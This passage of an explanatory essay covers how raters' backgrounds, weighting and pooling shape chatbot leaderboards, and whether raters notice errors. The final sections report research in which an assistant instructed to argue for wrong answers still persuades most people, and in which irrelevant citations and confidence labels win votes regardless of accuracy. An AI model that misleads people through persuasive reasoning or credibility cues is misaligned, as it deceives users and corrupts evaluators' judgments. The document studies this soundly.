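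But chance probably doesn't explain the whole age effect. The groups were similar in size, so chance should have moved ranks by similar amounts for age, ethnicity and politics. Even if chance caused all of the shifts for ethnicity and politics, the shift for age was about twice as large. A stricter check would be to split the same raters into three groups at random, many times, and see how far the ranks move. Petrova and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can try this.

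Prolific earns money when evaluators decide they need raters with known backgrounds, so the finding suits its business, which is a good reason to want an outside team to repeat the work. But members of Prolific's panel signed up to do online studies for money, so those who fill a quota for people over 55 are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age. If so, HUMAINE understates the differences between young and old.

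Another limitation of the scoring model is that it adds up separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so its estimated effect of being over 55 is the same for a Republican as for a Democrat. Petrova and colleagues checked whether combinations of traits matter by looking at tie rates, which measure how often people fail to choose between two models. In the US, combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups. In the UK, combinations of politics and ethnicity accounted for about half, but some of those groups were tiny, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. Two groups with the same tie rate can still choose opposite models, so the check doesn't show whether the rankings depend on combinations of traits.

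### Taste, knowledge and the questions people ask

Even if the age effect is real, HUMAINE doesn't explain it. Young people may prefer a livelier tone. They may know more about the subjects they raise and notice mistakes that others miss. Or they may judge as older people do but ask about different things.

Two groups of raters can vote differently because they ask about different topics, even if their preferences on each topic are the same. Suppose that young and old raters both prefer model A on 65% of questions about technology and 45% of questions about health. If young people ask three quarters of their questions about technology and the rest about health, and older people do the reverse, A wins 60% of young people's votes and 50% of older people's, a gap of ten points.

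The right response to a difference between groups of raters depends on its cause. If their tastes differ, no group is wrong, and a company might offer a choice of styles. If their knowledge differs, averaging the ratings is a mistake, because a nurse who rejects an answer for giving the wrong dose should outweigh ten people who liked it. If only their questions differ, the evaluator should report results by topic rather than by age.

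*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much the questions contribute. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to chatbots for the study. Participants held two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt in 50 words or fewer, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

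People's backgrounds affected what they asked. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between personal traits and topics, and 11% of these links were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people brought up elections and travel more than younger people did. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But every topic attracted people of many backgrounds.

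The topic in turn affected the ranking. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. A group that chose controversial topics more often would therefore have seemed to favour Zephyr, even if its members had the same preferences as everyone else.

Kirk and colleagues then compared regions, using equal numbers of each type of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa. These are the most striking moves among 21 models, but they deserve caution because the British and American samples of about 300 each left only some 900 people for the rest of the world. Kirk and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people barely separated the ten best models.

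Participants may rate answers differently because they asked different questions, so it helps to compare people who asked the same thing. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists, or something very close to it. People still disagreed about the answers when the prompts matched, and on that question the disagreement can hardly come from some of them knowing the right answer. This is decent evidence that individuals' tastes differ, but fourteen people are far too few to show that religious people as a group prefer one model and irreligious people another.

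Individual raters' preferences differed widely. In the American sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time against three others, compared with 25% for a random pick. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the US population less well than one chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. A model chosen by 100 white people suited the population slightly better on average, but suited people who were not white less well.

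There is less evidence about whether raters' knowledge affects their ratings. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers from chatbots and human therapists, and preferred the chatbots' answers. Age, gender and education did not significantly predict the ratings, but having been in therapy did. It also changed how people judged one chatbot relative to another. The sample was limited, so the study may have missed smaller effects of age or education. Still, therapy experience mattered most, and an evaluator who recorded only the usual census categories would have missed it.

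Experience of therapy may change people's tastes as well as what they know. To separate the two, researchers can give raters the relevant facts and ask them to vote again. This should shrink the differences in votes that come from knowledge but not those that come from taste.

### The same people two years later

If people's preferences are stable and personal, a chatbot that learns them should please its user more than one that learns what everybody likes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries. Between the two studies, the share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Even so, 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an ideal chatbot in 2023 still reflected their preferences. That figure may overstate how stable their preferences were, because people tend to agree with their own past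 statements when they see them again. Nearly half edited their instructions, but most of the edits were small.

Each participant talked to four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model. A second had extra training on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants. A third was trained on the pooled ratings and also adapted to the participant's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but was given a written description of the participant.

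| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the participant's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's feedback, and adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points. Other methods might gain more from a person's history, but this result suggests that people's preferences overlap a great deal.

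The versions given written descriptions got lower ratings. Some participants got a version given only facts such as their age, gender and employment, and they rated it lowest, at 52 on average. This is weaker evidence against the value of demographics than it looks, because the versions with descriptions also wrote shorter answers, and participants generally liked longer ones.

People are also inconsistent, which limits how well any fact about them can predict their votes. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate and rank the same four conversations, and the model with the highest rating came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time. The researchers also gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and stated values, and asked it to predict how that person would rank the conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part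 of that gain must come from preferences that nearly everyone shares, so the profile added at most about 15 percentage points.

### What a national arena can show

All the PRISM participants took part in English, so its regional differences had little to do with the language of the answers. In a national arena, both language and country can affect the ratings. France's culture ministry and the government's digital directorate opened one, compar:IA, in October 2024. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) reported more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. French made up 89% of the prompts, compared with 1.5% in a large public set of conversations from Arena's founders.

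The site's ranking can't be assumed to show what the French want from a chatbot. Visitors need no account, and the team collects no information on their age, education or occupation. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science and education account for almost a third of prompts. PIX, a national programme that teaches and certifies digital skills, expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site during 2026. Termignon and colleagues say the site's publicity may also encourage questions about French language and culture that people would rarely ask in daily life. They describe the ranking as indicative and mainly educational.

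One result seems to show a national preference. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, and two models from the French company Mistral came second and third. Their writing might suit French readers better, or visitors might be loyal to a French company. Visitors would find it difficult to favour a company when the answers were unnamed, but in 19% of the votes they had chosen the two models and so knew which were competing.

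The two Mistral models also use a lot of bold type, lists and headings. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the rankings for formatting, these models fell to 15th and 24th, and a third Mistral model fell from ninth to 33rd. Much of their success was therefore associated with formatting, which voters elsewhere might also reward. HUMAINE supports this interpretation, since its British and American raters ranked a Mistral model near the top.

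The adjustment doesn't rule out a national preference, because the answers with the most formatting may also have been written in the best French. An evaluator could isolate the effect of country by asking French speakers in France, Belgium and Senegal to judge the same answers, and the effect of language by asking bilingual raters to judge the same models in French and in English. The compar:IA team has been adapting the site to other languages since November 2025, starting with Denmark. Several countries will then use the same voting procedure, though their visitors will still write different prompts.

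### Studies in which background hardly mattered

Some researchers have compared groups of raters and found little difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 550 people everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the buyer hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. All the raters who judged it preferred to wait. The researchers collected ten judgements on each of 2,262 dilemmas and counted how often each group chose the action that showed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness.

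Different groups of raters chose the empathetic action at similar rates. English and American raters both chose it 42% of the time, while women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The youngest raters chose it 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. That gap would be larger than chance would be likely to produce if all the ratings were independent, but each person gave about 42 of them, so a few unusual young raters could have produced it.

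These averages can hide disagreement. If young people chose the empathetic action in one half of the dilemmas and older people chose it in the other half, both groups would average 50% while disagreeing every time. The raters were also choosing what a person should do, and people who agree about that may still disagree about which chatbot says it best. The study is better evidence that British and American raters share broad views about how people should act than that they would rank chatbots the same way.

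In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people, nearly all of them working in advertising and marketing, to judge marketing insights and campaign ideas that 16 models had written for 100 brands. Removing the few raters from outside the industry left the ranking of the models essentially unchanged.

That is weak evidence about whether professional knowledge matters, because a small minority can't move an average far. Suppose that 5% of the votes came from outsiders, who preferred model A 35% of the time, while professionals preferred it 55% of the time. The overall figure would be 54%, and removing the outsiders would raise it by only one point, even though the groups differ by 20 points. A fair test would be to recruit similar numbers of professionals and outsiders and compare their votes directly.

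Bhat and colleagues' comparisons by age and gender are more useful, because those groups were larger. They found no significant differences in how the groups ranked the models, although men put DeepSeek Chat first and women put DeepSeek Reasoner first. Australian and British raters also favoured DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3. All the models were close, and the top one would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time. Non-binary raters made just 128 comparisons, and by their scores, their favourite would beat their least favourite about 85% of the time. Bhat and colleagues rightly attribute this larger gap to chance, since so few votes were spread over 16 models.

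Age may have mattered more in HUMAINE because participants chose their own topics. It made the most difference of the three traits examined there, but little difference in the studies by Bhat and colleagues, who gave everyone the same kinds of marketing brief, and Taubenfeld and colleagues, who wrote the dilemmas in advance. We would expect this pattern if young and old people differ more in what they ask than in how they judge. But the marketing raters were mostly mid-career professionals with similar training, and they judged ideas of fewer than 50 words, which left little room for differences in tone. Having people of different ages judge the same full-length conversations would help show whether this explanation is right.

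### Deciding whom to recruit

An evaluator should start by asking what might make the chatbot's users judge it differently from one another. Age is worth recording, given HUMAINE's result. For a specialised product, direct experience may matter more, such as having had the illness, filed the kind of tax return or taught the subject. It also helps to have raters judge responses to a shared set of prompts, which shows whether groups judge differently, and to their own prompts, which shows what each group would meet in practice.

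The number of raters needed depends on the smallest difference worth finding. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour and the median session lasted about fifteen minutes, so one comparison cost roughly £2.25 in wages. The table shows what it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how often two groups prefer one model to another, if each group is split fairly evenly between the two models.

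| Difference between the groups | Decisive votes from each group | Wages for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 100 | £450 |
| 10 percentage points | 390 | £1,760 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,570 | £7,070 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 | £44,100 |

These figures cover one pair of models and leave out ties and the recruiting company's fees. A ranking can need fewer votes per pair because it also compares models through shared opponents, but few budgets will cover many models and many groups at once. The evaluator should also name the groups of interest before collecting votes. Testing 22 groups at the usual 5% level will produce about one significant result by chance, on average, even if background makes no difference.

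## Weighting raters and reporting disagreement between groups

Groups of raters are seldom represented in the proportions an evaluator wants, and even a recruited panel can be unbalanced on purpose. HUMAINE's demographic groups were similar in size, so ethnic minorities had a larger share of the votes than of the population. Post-stratification corrects this kind of imbalance by giving some groups' votes more weight and others' less. To set the weights, the evaluator first has to decide which population the result should describe.

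### Choosing whose ranking it is

A ranking meant to represent all adults has to include people who have never used a chatbot. Such a ranking suits a government that is putting a chatbot on a public website. A company usually cares more about the people who use its product, and it must decide whether to count each customer once or each message once. If it counts messages, someone who sends fifty a day has fifty times the influence of someone who sends one. Arena counts votes, so its most frequent voters have the most influence.

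The people an answer affects may not be the ones who asked for it. When a hospital uses a chatbot to draft discharge instructions, nurses type the prompts and patients follow the advice. Nurses may like a short draft that they can check quickly, while patients may prefer one that explains what to do if the pain comes back. Each group can rank the models correctly by its own standards and still disagree with the other about which is best. No statistical method can determine which group should decide, so the evaluator has to choose and publish that choice next to the ranking.

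Weighting raters who wrote their own prompts also changes the mix of questions. If older people ask more about health, giving their votes more weight gives health questions more weight too. This is useful when the aim is to forecast how the models will do with that population. An evaluator who already knows what people will use the product for can weight the prompts directly. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interface to Arena's data in which users pick kinds of prompt, set a weight for each and see how the ranking changes.

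### Reweighting the votes

Suppose 1,000 people compare models A and B. Of these, 800 are young and prefer A 60% of the time, and 200 are older and prefer A 40% of the time. A wins 560 votes, or 56%, which is a lead of about 42 Arena points. In the target population, however, only 40% are young. Counting each group in its proper proportion gives:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

A now trails by about 14 points, so B wins, although nobody has changed their vote.

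The evaluator can get the same result by weighting each vote by the group's share of the target divided by its share of the voters. Each young person's vote counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times, and each older person's counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times. To weight a whole leaderboard, the evaluator applies each voter's weight to their battles when fitting the Bradley-Terry scores.

The votes in this example could support several rankings, depending on the target:

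| Target population | Share who are young | Preference for A | A's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voters as they came | 80% | 56% | +42 |
| Users of a product popular with the young | 70% | 54% | +28 |
| All adults | 40% | 48% | −14 |
| Patients at a clinic for older people | 10% | 42% | −56 |

A wins whenever more than half of the target population is young.

Weighting by several traits at once can involve many groups. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36 combinations, and some will have hardly any raters. A common solution is raking, which adjusts the weights until the age shares match the population, then does the same for ethnicity and politics, and repeats the cycle until all three match at once. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait, not for each combination.

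### What the weights cost

An older voter with a weight of 3 has six times the influence of a young one, so the result depends heavily on 200 people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted result from 500 people. The margin of error rises from about 3 percentage points to more than 4. The unweighted votes seemed to show clearly that people prefer A, but the weighted figure of 48% is too uncertain to show that they prefer B.

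An evaluator who can recruit more voters should spend the money on the group with fewer voters. Another 1,000 young voters would reduce the margin of error by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while another 200 older voters would reduce it by more than a point.

Weighting reduces precision most when a group has very few voters relative to its share of the target population. If people over 75 make up 10% of the target population but only five of the 1,000 voters, each of the five gets a weight of 20, and the effective sample size falls to about 355. Evaluators can cap such weights or merge the over-75s with the next age band. Either step makes the result more stable but relies on the assumption that the oldest people have much the same preferences as other voters.

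### Partial pooling

Small groups also make it hard to score chatbots separately for each group. Fitting a separate model to each group produces erratic scores when votes are few, while fitting one model to everyone hides the differences between groups. Partial pooling is a compromise, and a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model is one way to do it. The model gives each chatbot a strength shared by all groups plus an adjustment for each group, and it pulls an adjustment towards zero when the group has few votes.

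HUMAINE's ranking works this way. For a particular rater comparing A with B, Petrova and colleagues calculate A's advantage, η (eta), as

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

where θ (theta) is a model's shared strength and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The chances that A wins, ties or loses then stand in the ratio

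e^η : ν : e^(−η)

where ν again sets how common ties are. This is Davidson's rule for ties in a different notation. The odds of a win against a loss are e^(2η), so an advantage of 0.1 is worth about 35 Arena points.

The size of the adjustments depends on a number, τ (tau), which the model estimates separately for age, ethnicity and politics. The more the age groups differ in how they vote, the larger τ for age is, and the larger the age adjustments can be. Petrova and colleagues set the starting assumptions so that, before any votes come in, a typical adjustment is only about 15 Arena points. Large differences between groups therefore appear in the results only when many votes support them.

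Suppose, in a simplified case with two models, that A's lead over B usually varies between groups by about 20 points either way, and that in one group it is 40 points higher than overall. Partial pooling keeps only about 6 points of that 40-point difference if the group has cast 50 votes on the pair, about 16 if it has cast 200, and about 35 if it has cast 2,000.

Petrova and colleagues produce an overall ranking by averaging each model's group adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population, and adding the result to the model's shared strength. Survey researchers call this combination multilevel regression and post-stratification. When a rater's trait is missing, the statistical model sets that adjustment to zero, which treats the rater as average. This is misleading if, for example, people who decline to name a party differ from those who do.

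Until a small group with unusual preferences has cast enough votes, partial pooling will make it look more like everyone else than it is. An evaluator should print the number of votes beside each group's score so that readers can tell real agreement from a lack of data.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can't make up for a group with no voters. HUMAINE recruited only in the US and the UK, so its data can't yield a ranking for India. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, so an open arena that records only a visitor's language and approximate country can't weight by age. HUMAINE did not stratify by gender, education or socioeconomic status, so its weights may leave imbalances in these uncorrected.

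Differences between volunteers and other people of the same age are harder to spot. Suppose that, in the earlier example, only one in ten older people in the target population resembles the older people who voted, and the rest would prefer A 55% of the time. Then about 56% of the whole target population prefers A. The unweighted estimate happened to be correct, and weighting made it wrong.

Opinion polls can help measure how serious this problem is, because their results can be checked against government surveys. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, analysed more than 30,000 interviews with members of three online volunteer panels. On 24 questions with reliable federal figures, the unweighted answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best weighting method only reduced the error to about 6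 points.

The choice of weighting traits mattered more than the method. On questions about political engagement, the panels were off by 22.3 points. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region removed only 2.9 points of that error. When Mercer and colleagues also used party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity, they removed 11.7 points. Complex methods never beat plain raking by more than 0.3 points on average. Larger samples hardly helped either. With raking, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3.

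The corresponding trait for chatbot ratings may be enthusiasm for chatbots. An evaluator can ask raters how often they use one and weight by the answer, if a good survey has measured how often the population does. But no official statistics record which chatbot people prefer, so nobody can calculate how much error remains after weighting. The closest substitute is to have a small random sample of the population judge some of the same models, then compare its votes with the weighted result.

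### One score, group scores or personal rankings

Even a correctly weighted average can hide a minority's consistent objection. If 90% of people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and the other 10% prefer B 90% of the time, A still wins 55% of the votes. The overall score is right for an organisation that must give everyone the same model and wants to please as many people as possible, but it is little use to someone in the 10%.

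In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens on a large scale. They divided about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models by language, language family and task, and fitted 388 separate rankings. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places across language families. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last among voters using Arabic, Hausa and other Afro-Asiatic languages.

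Some of those shifts are probably real, since a model can write well in one language and badly in another. But Moondra and colleagues accepted any group with at least 50 votes, which is too few for even one vote per model when ranking 52 models. They also judged each ranking by how well it predicted the same votes they had used to fit it, and 52 adjustable scores can be made to fit almost any 50 votes. In their own example of Italian creative writing, a ranking put four models in order although the votes had compared them only in two separate pairs. They found that scores were more widely spread in language groups than in random groups, but small groups produce wide spreads by chance, so the comparison is informative only if the random groups were equally small.

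They also found five rankings such that, for 96% of the votes, at least one of the five had given the actual winner good odds. The overall ranking did so for 21%. This is a weak test, because any ranking with wide gaps between models would pass it for nearly every vote if paired with its own reverse, since one of the two always places the winner higher.

When an evaluator publishes many small rankings, a model's maker can also easily find a flattering one and advertise it truthfully. If ten models are equally good and there are twenty independent group rankings, any given model has an 88% chance of coming first in at least one by luck. Besides naming the groups in advance, an evaluator can use partial pooling, which removes many of these accidental winners.

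The best protection is to test a specialised ranking on new votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict a separate leaderboard for each prompt, then used it to send the prompt to the model it ranked highest. They entered this system on Arena in January 2025, and it took first place. Visitors were judging answers to new prompts, so a method that had only memorised old votes would not have done so well. The result shows that the best model depends on the question, but it does not show how much the best model also depends on the person.

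An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a single target population can look for models that no group dislikes too much. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each model a probability of serving a user, and chose the probabilities to make the worst-served group's win rate as high as possible. When they pooled all the Arena votes in their data, Gemini 2.5 Pro received all of the probability. When they applied the method to four language groups, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4 also received a share. On votes they had held back, the worst-served groups did better and the best-served did slightly worse. Few companies would assign models to customers at random, but these four models make a sensible shortlist. Some evaluators use a stricter version of this idea for political answers, requiring approval from opposing camps.

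The finest division gives each rater a personal ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted personal rankings for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times on a set of 20 models. The Bradley-Terry versions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

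Noise is at least as good an explanation for much of that result. The users wrote 59 different prompts on average, which gives each model about six battles per user. When Gârbacea and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the same votes, the correlation rose to 0.43. Elo starts every model at the same score and moves it by at most 32 points per battle, which limits the effect of a lucky win, much as partial pooling does. Because the votes were the same, a change in people's tastes can't explain the increase. A better check would be to split each user's votes in half and see whether the two halves produce similar rankings.

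Some personal habits do persist across tasks. In *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), annotators who often chose "neutral" when judging the helpfulness of answers also tended to do so when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73. However, only ten people did both tasks, and how often someone calls a tie doesn't show which model they prefer.

How much users would gain from personal rankings is more useful to know than how much those rankings differ. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how widely tastes vary from about 115,000 Arena votes and then simulated users with those tastes. For 53% of the simulated users, the best of ten models was not Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average user's favourite. Yet giving each user their own best model won only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users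 whose best model was a different one would prefer it to Gemini 2.5 Pro only about 60% of the time.

Those figures assume that the platform knows each user's tastes perfectly. When Fradkin and colleagues had the platform learn those tastes from 40 votes per person, starting from the average user and adjusting as votes came in, the win rate fell to 53%. Even 53% may be too high, because their data can't separate lasting tastes from what a person wanted that day. Telling Gemini about the user's tastes did better, with a predicted win rate of 68%, but no real users judged those answers. The real participants in PRISM-X got no such benefit from written descriptions.

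## Testing whether raters can tell accurate answers from convincing ones

Weighting can give every group of raters its proper share of the vote, but it can't correct a mistake that all the groups make. An evaluator who cares about accuracy therefore also has to find out how often raters notice errors.

Patients typically start labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, at 100 mg twice a day. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed some people a chatbot's answer with that dose and others nearly the same answer with a dose of 500 mg. Both answers ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional. Readers can't identify the dangerous answer from its wording, so they have to know the dose already or look it up.

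Most people who ask a chatbot about a dose don't already know it. Looking it up takes longer than reading the answer and removes much of the reason for using a chatbot. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least monthly, and only 14 said they always verified the answers. One of the eight users they interviewed said she probably wouldn't check a source if she were in a rush, because it would be extra work. Yet 95% of the people surveyed were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate.

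Readers who don't check an answer have to rely on credibility cues, visible features such as length, a confident tone or a list of sources that make an answer seem reliable whether or not it is. These cues are useful when they are hard to fake. A person who cites ten papers has usually spent some time finding them, but a chatbot can add ten links in seconds, even if the linked pages don't support its claims.

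### Citations that win votes

The chatbots on Search Arena link to their sources, so a visitor can in principle check each claim. Miroyan and colleagues used the votes there to test whether visitors care if a linked page supports the claim. They took roughly 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, 780 in all, and collected more than 20,000 web pages. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to split the answers into claims, pair each claim with the page cited for it, and label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of these labels.

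Miroyan and colleagues then counted the three kinds of citation in each answer and added the difference between the two answers in each count to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + 0.29 × (A's lead in supporting citations) + 0.27 × (A's lead in irrelevant citations) + a term for contradicting citations

Chatbot strengths are on a logarithmic scale here, and the leads are normalised so that their coefficients can be compared. If one unit is a typical gap between two answers, a chatbot that leads by one unit in supporting citations wins 57.2% of battles against an equally strong opponent. With the same lead in irrelevant citations, it wins 56.7%.

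Visitors who followed the links should have rewarded supporting citations much more than irrelevant ones. The nearly equal coefficients suggest that few visitors followed the links and that the presence of a link is enough to attract votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, but that doesn't show that visitors caught them, because the data may include too few such citations to detect an effect.

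These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, because nobody assigned citations to answers at random. A thorough answer makes more claims and so tends to have more citations of every kind, and visitors may have been rewarding the thoroughness. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false, so a visitor could vote for an answer with poor citations and still be right about its content. When Miroyan and colleagues looked at irrelevant citations, they found that models sometimes invented a connection, but sometimes cited a loosely related page or drew an inference slightly beyond the source.

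Length had a coefficient of 0.334, larger than that of any citation measure and equivalent to winning about 58% of battles. Steyvers and colleagues had reported a similar preference for longer answers in 2024. On factual lookups, such as the date of a painting, the length coefficient fell to 0.156, or about 54%. The total number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. Citation count mattered most when people asked for analysis. It had no significant effect when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because people who can try out the advice rely less on citations to judge it.

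The kind of source mattered less. Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, with coefficients from 0.057 to 0.073, while answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, at −0.071. When Miroyan and colleagues read the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too long and broad for the question, or out of date for a question about recent events. In one battle about sports news, the winner had cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more current information. The negative coefficient therefore doesn't show that visitors distrust Wikipedia.

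Miroyan and colleagues also compared votes with accuracy more directly. They gave ten of the search models 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with an answer key. All ten models scored between 89% and 93%, but their win rates on Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-search, which had the lowest win rate, answered 91.2% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest. Accuracy on simple facts therefore can't explain the ranking. But the comparison doesn't show that visitors ignore errors, because the questions were too easy to separate the models and most people on Search Arena asked for something other than a simple fact.

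A test that changed only whether a model could search gave somewhat more encouraging results. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on Arena's general site, and turned off the links so that they couldn't sway the votes. The two versions did about equally well over 544 battles, but visitors preferred the version with search on factual lookups. Search also makes Gemini models much more accurate on SimpleQA, so visitors rewarded something associated with accuracy even when they saw no links. They may have recognised the right fact, or they may have liked answers with more exact dates and figures.

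### A label worth as much as being right

Researchers have to assign a cue at random to find out whether it changes people's judgement. Warren and colleagues did this with 5,151 American adults who use chatbots. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer for at least 30 seconds, then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The question was about the dose of labetalol, the care of a snake plant, or the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. The wrong answer about the plant was to water it every day, and the wrong answer about the block was 8 instead of 2, the result of multiplying force by mass instead of dividing. Most participants also saw an indicator, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence, showing that the chatbot's confidence was high or low.

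| Among people who saw a confidence indicator | Average accuracy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

Raters scored correct answers 0.15 points higher on average than wrong ones, and high-confidence answers 0.15 points higher than low-confidence ones. A gap of 0.15 points is small compared with how much ratings varied between people. If we pick one person who saw a correct answer and another who saw a wrong one, the first gives the higher rating only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

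The indicator made about the same difference to wrong answers as to right ones. If the two effects add up, a wrong answer with high confidence would average about 3.69 and a correct answer with low confidence about 3.70, so the indicator was enough to offset the effect of the error. People can reasonably use such a label, since a chatbot's confidence might partly reflect its reliability, but they infer a lot from it. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer.

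Some participants saw icons for sources under the answer instead. They did not rate its accuracy significantly higher than people who saw no indicator did, which is a reason for caution about Search Arena's citation results. Icons in a screenshot are a weaker cue than a page full of links, but if any sign of sources made people believe an answer, the icons should have had a clearer effect.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right, and this changed how much they trusted the chatbot. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

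The experiment used only three questions, and another three might have produced a larger or smaller gap. It also showed people one answer at a time, while a battle shows two together. A visitor who sees 100 mg in one answer and 500 mg in the other knows that something is wrong, and might then look up the correct figure or just guess.

### Assistants that argue for the wrong answer

Unlike a screenshot, a chatbot can reply to a reader who doubts its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and say how sure they were. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor". In three of the four experiments, this was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first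 four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

The table gives the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's view before the fifth conversation | Told the correct answers? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
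|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers came to trust the bad assistant less. Among people who didn't learn them, the difference in trust between the two assistants, 38% versus 48%, was not significant. Visitors to an arena usually don't learn which answer was right, so evaluators shouldn't assume that casting hundreds of votes makes people better at spotting errors.

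Much of the persuasion came from the reasons an assistant gave. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single line stating the supposedly correct answer, the share of people who switched fell from 42% to 17%. Explanations normally help readers judge a claim, but these also made wrong claims easier to believe.

Among people who were unsure, the planned tests found no advantage for true claims. In the first experiment, people switched to a false answer 82% of the time and to a true one 76% of the time. But there were only about 60 people on each side of that comparison, so the difference has a margin of error of around 15 points. The experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of several points for true claims.

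Jones and colleagues therefore pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the participant disagreed with the assistant, leaving out those where the assistant's record could have affected the result. Assistants persuaded people 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71% when they argued for the wrong one. This advantage for the right answer was about 1 percentage point among people who were initially 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

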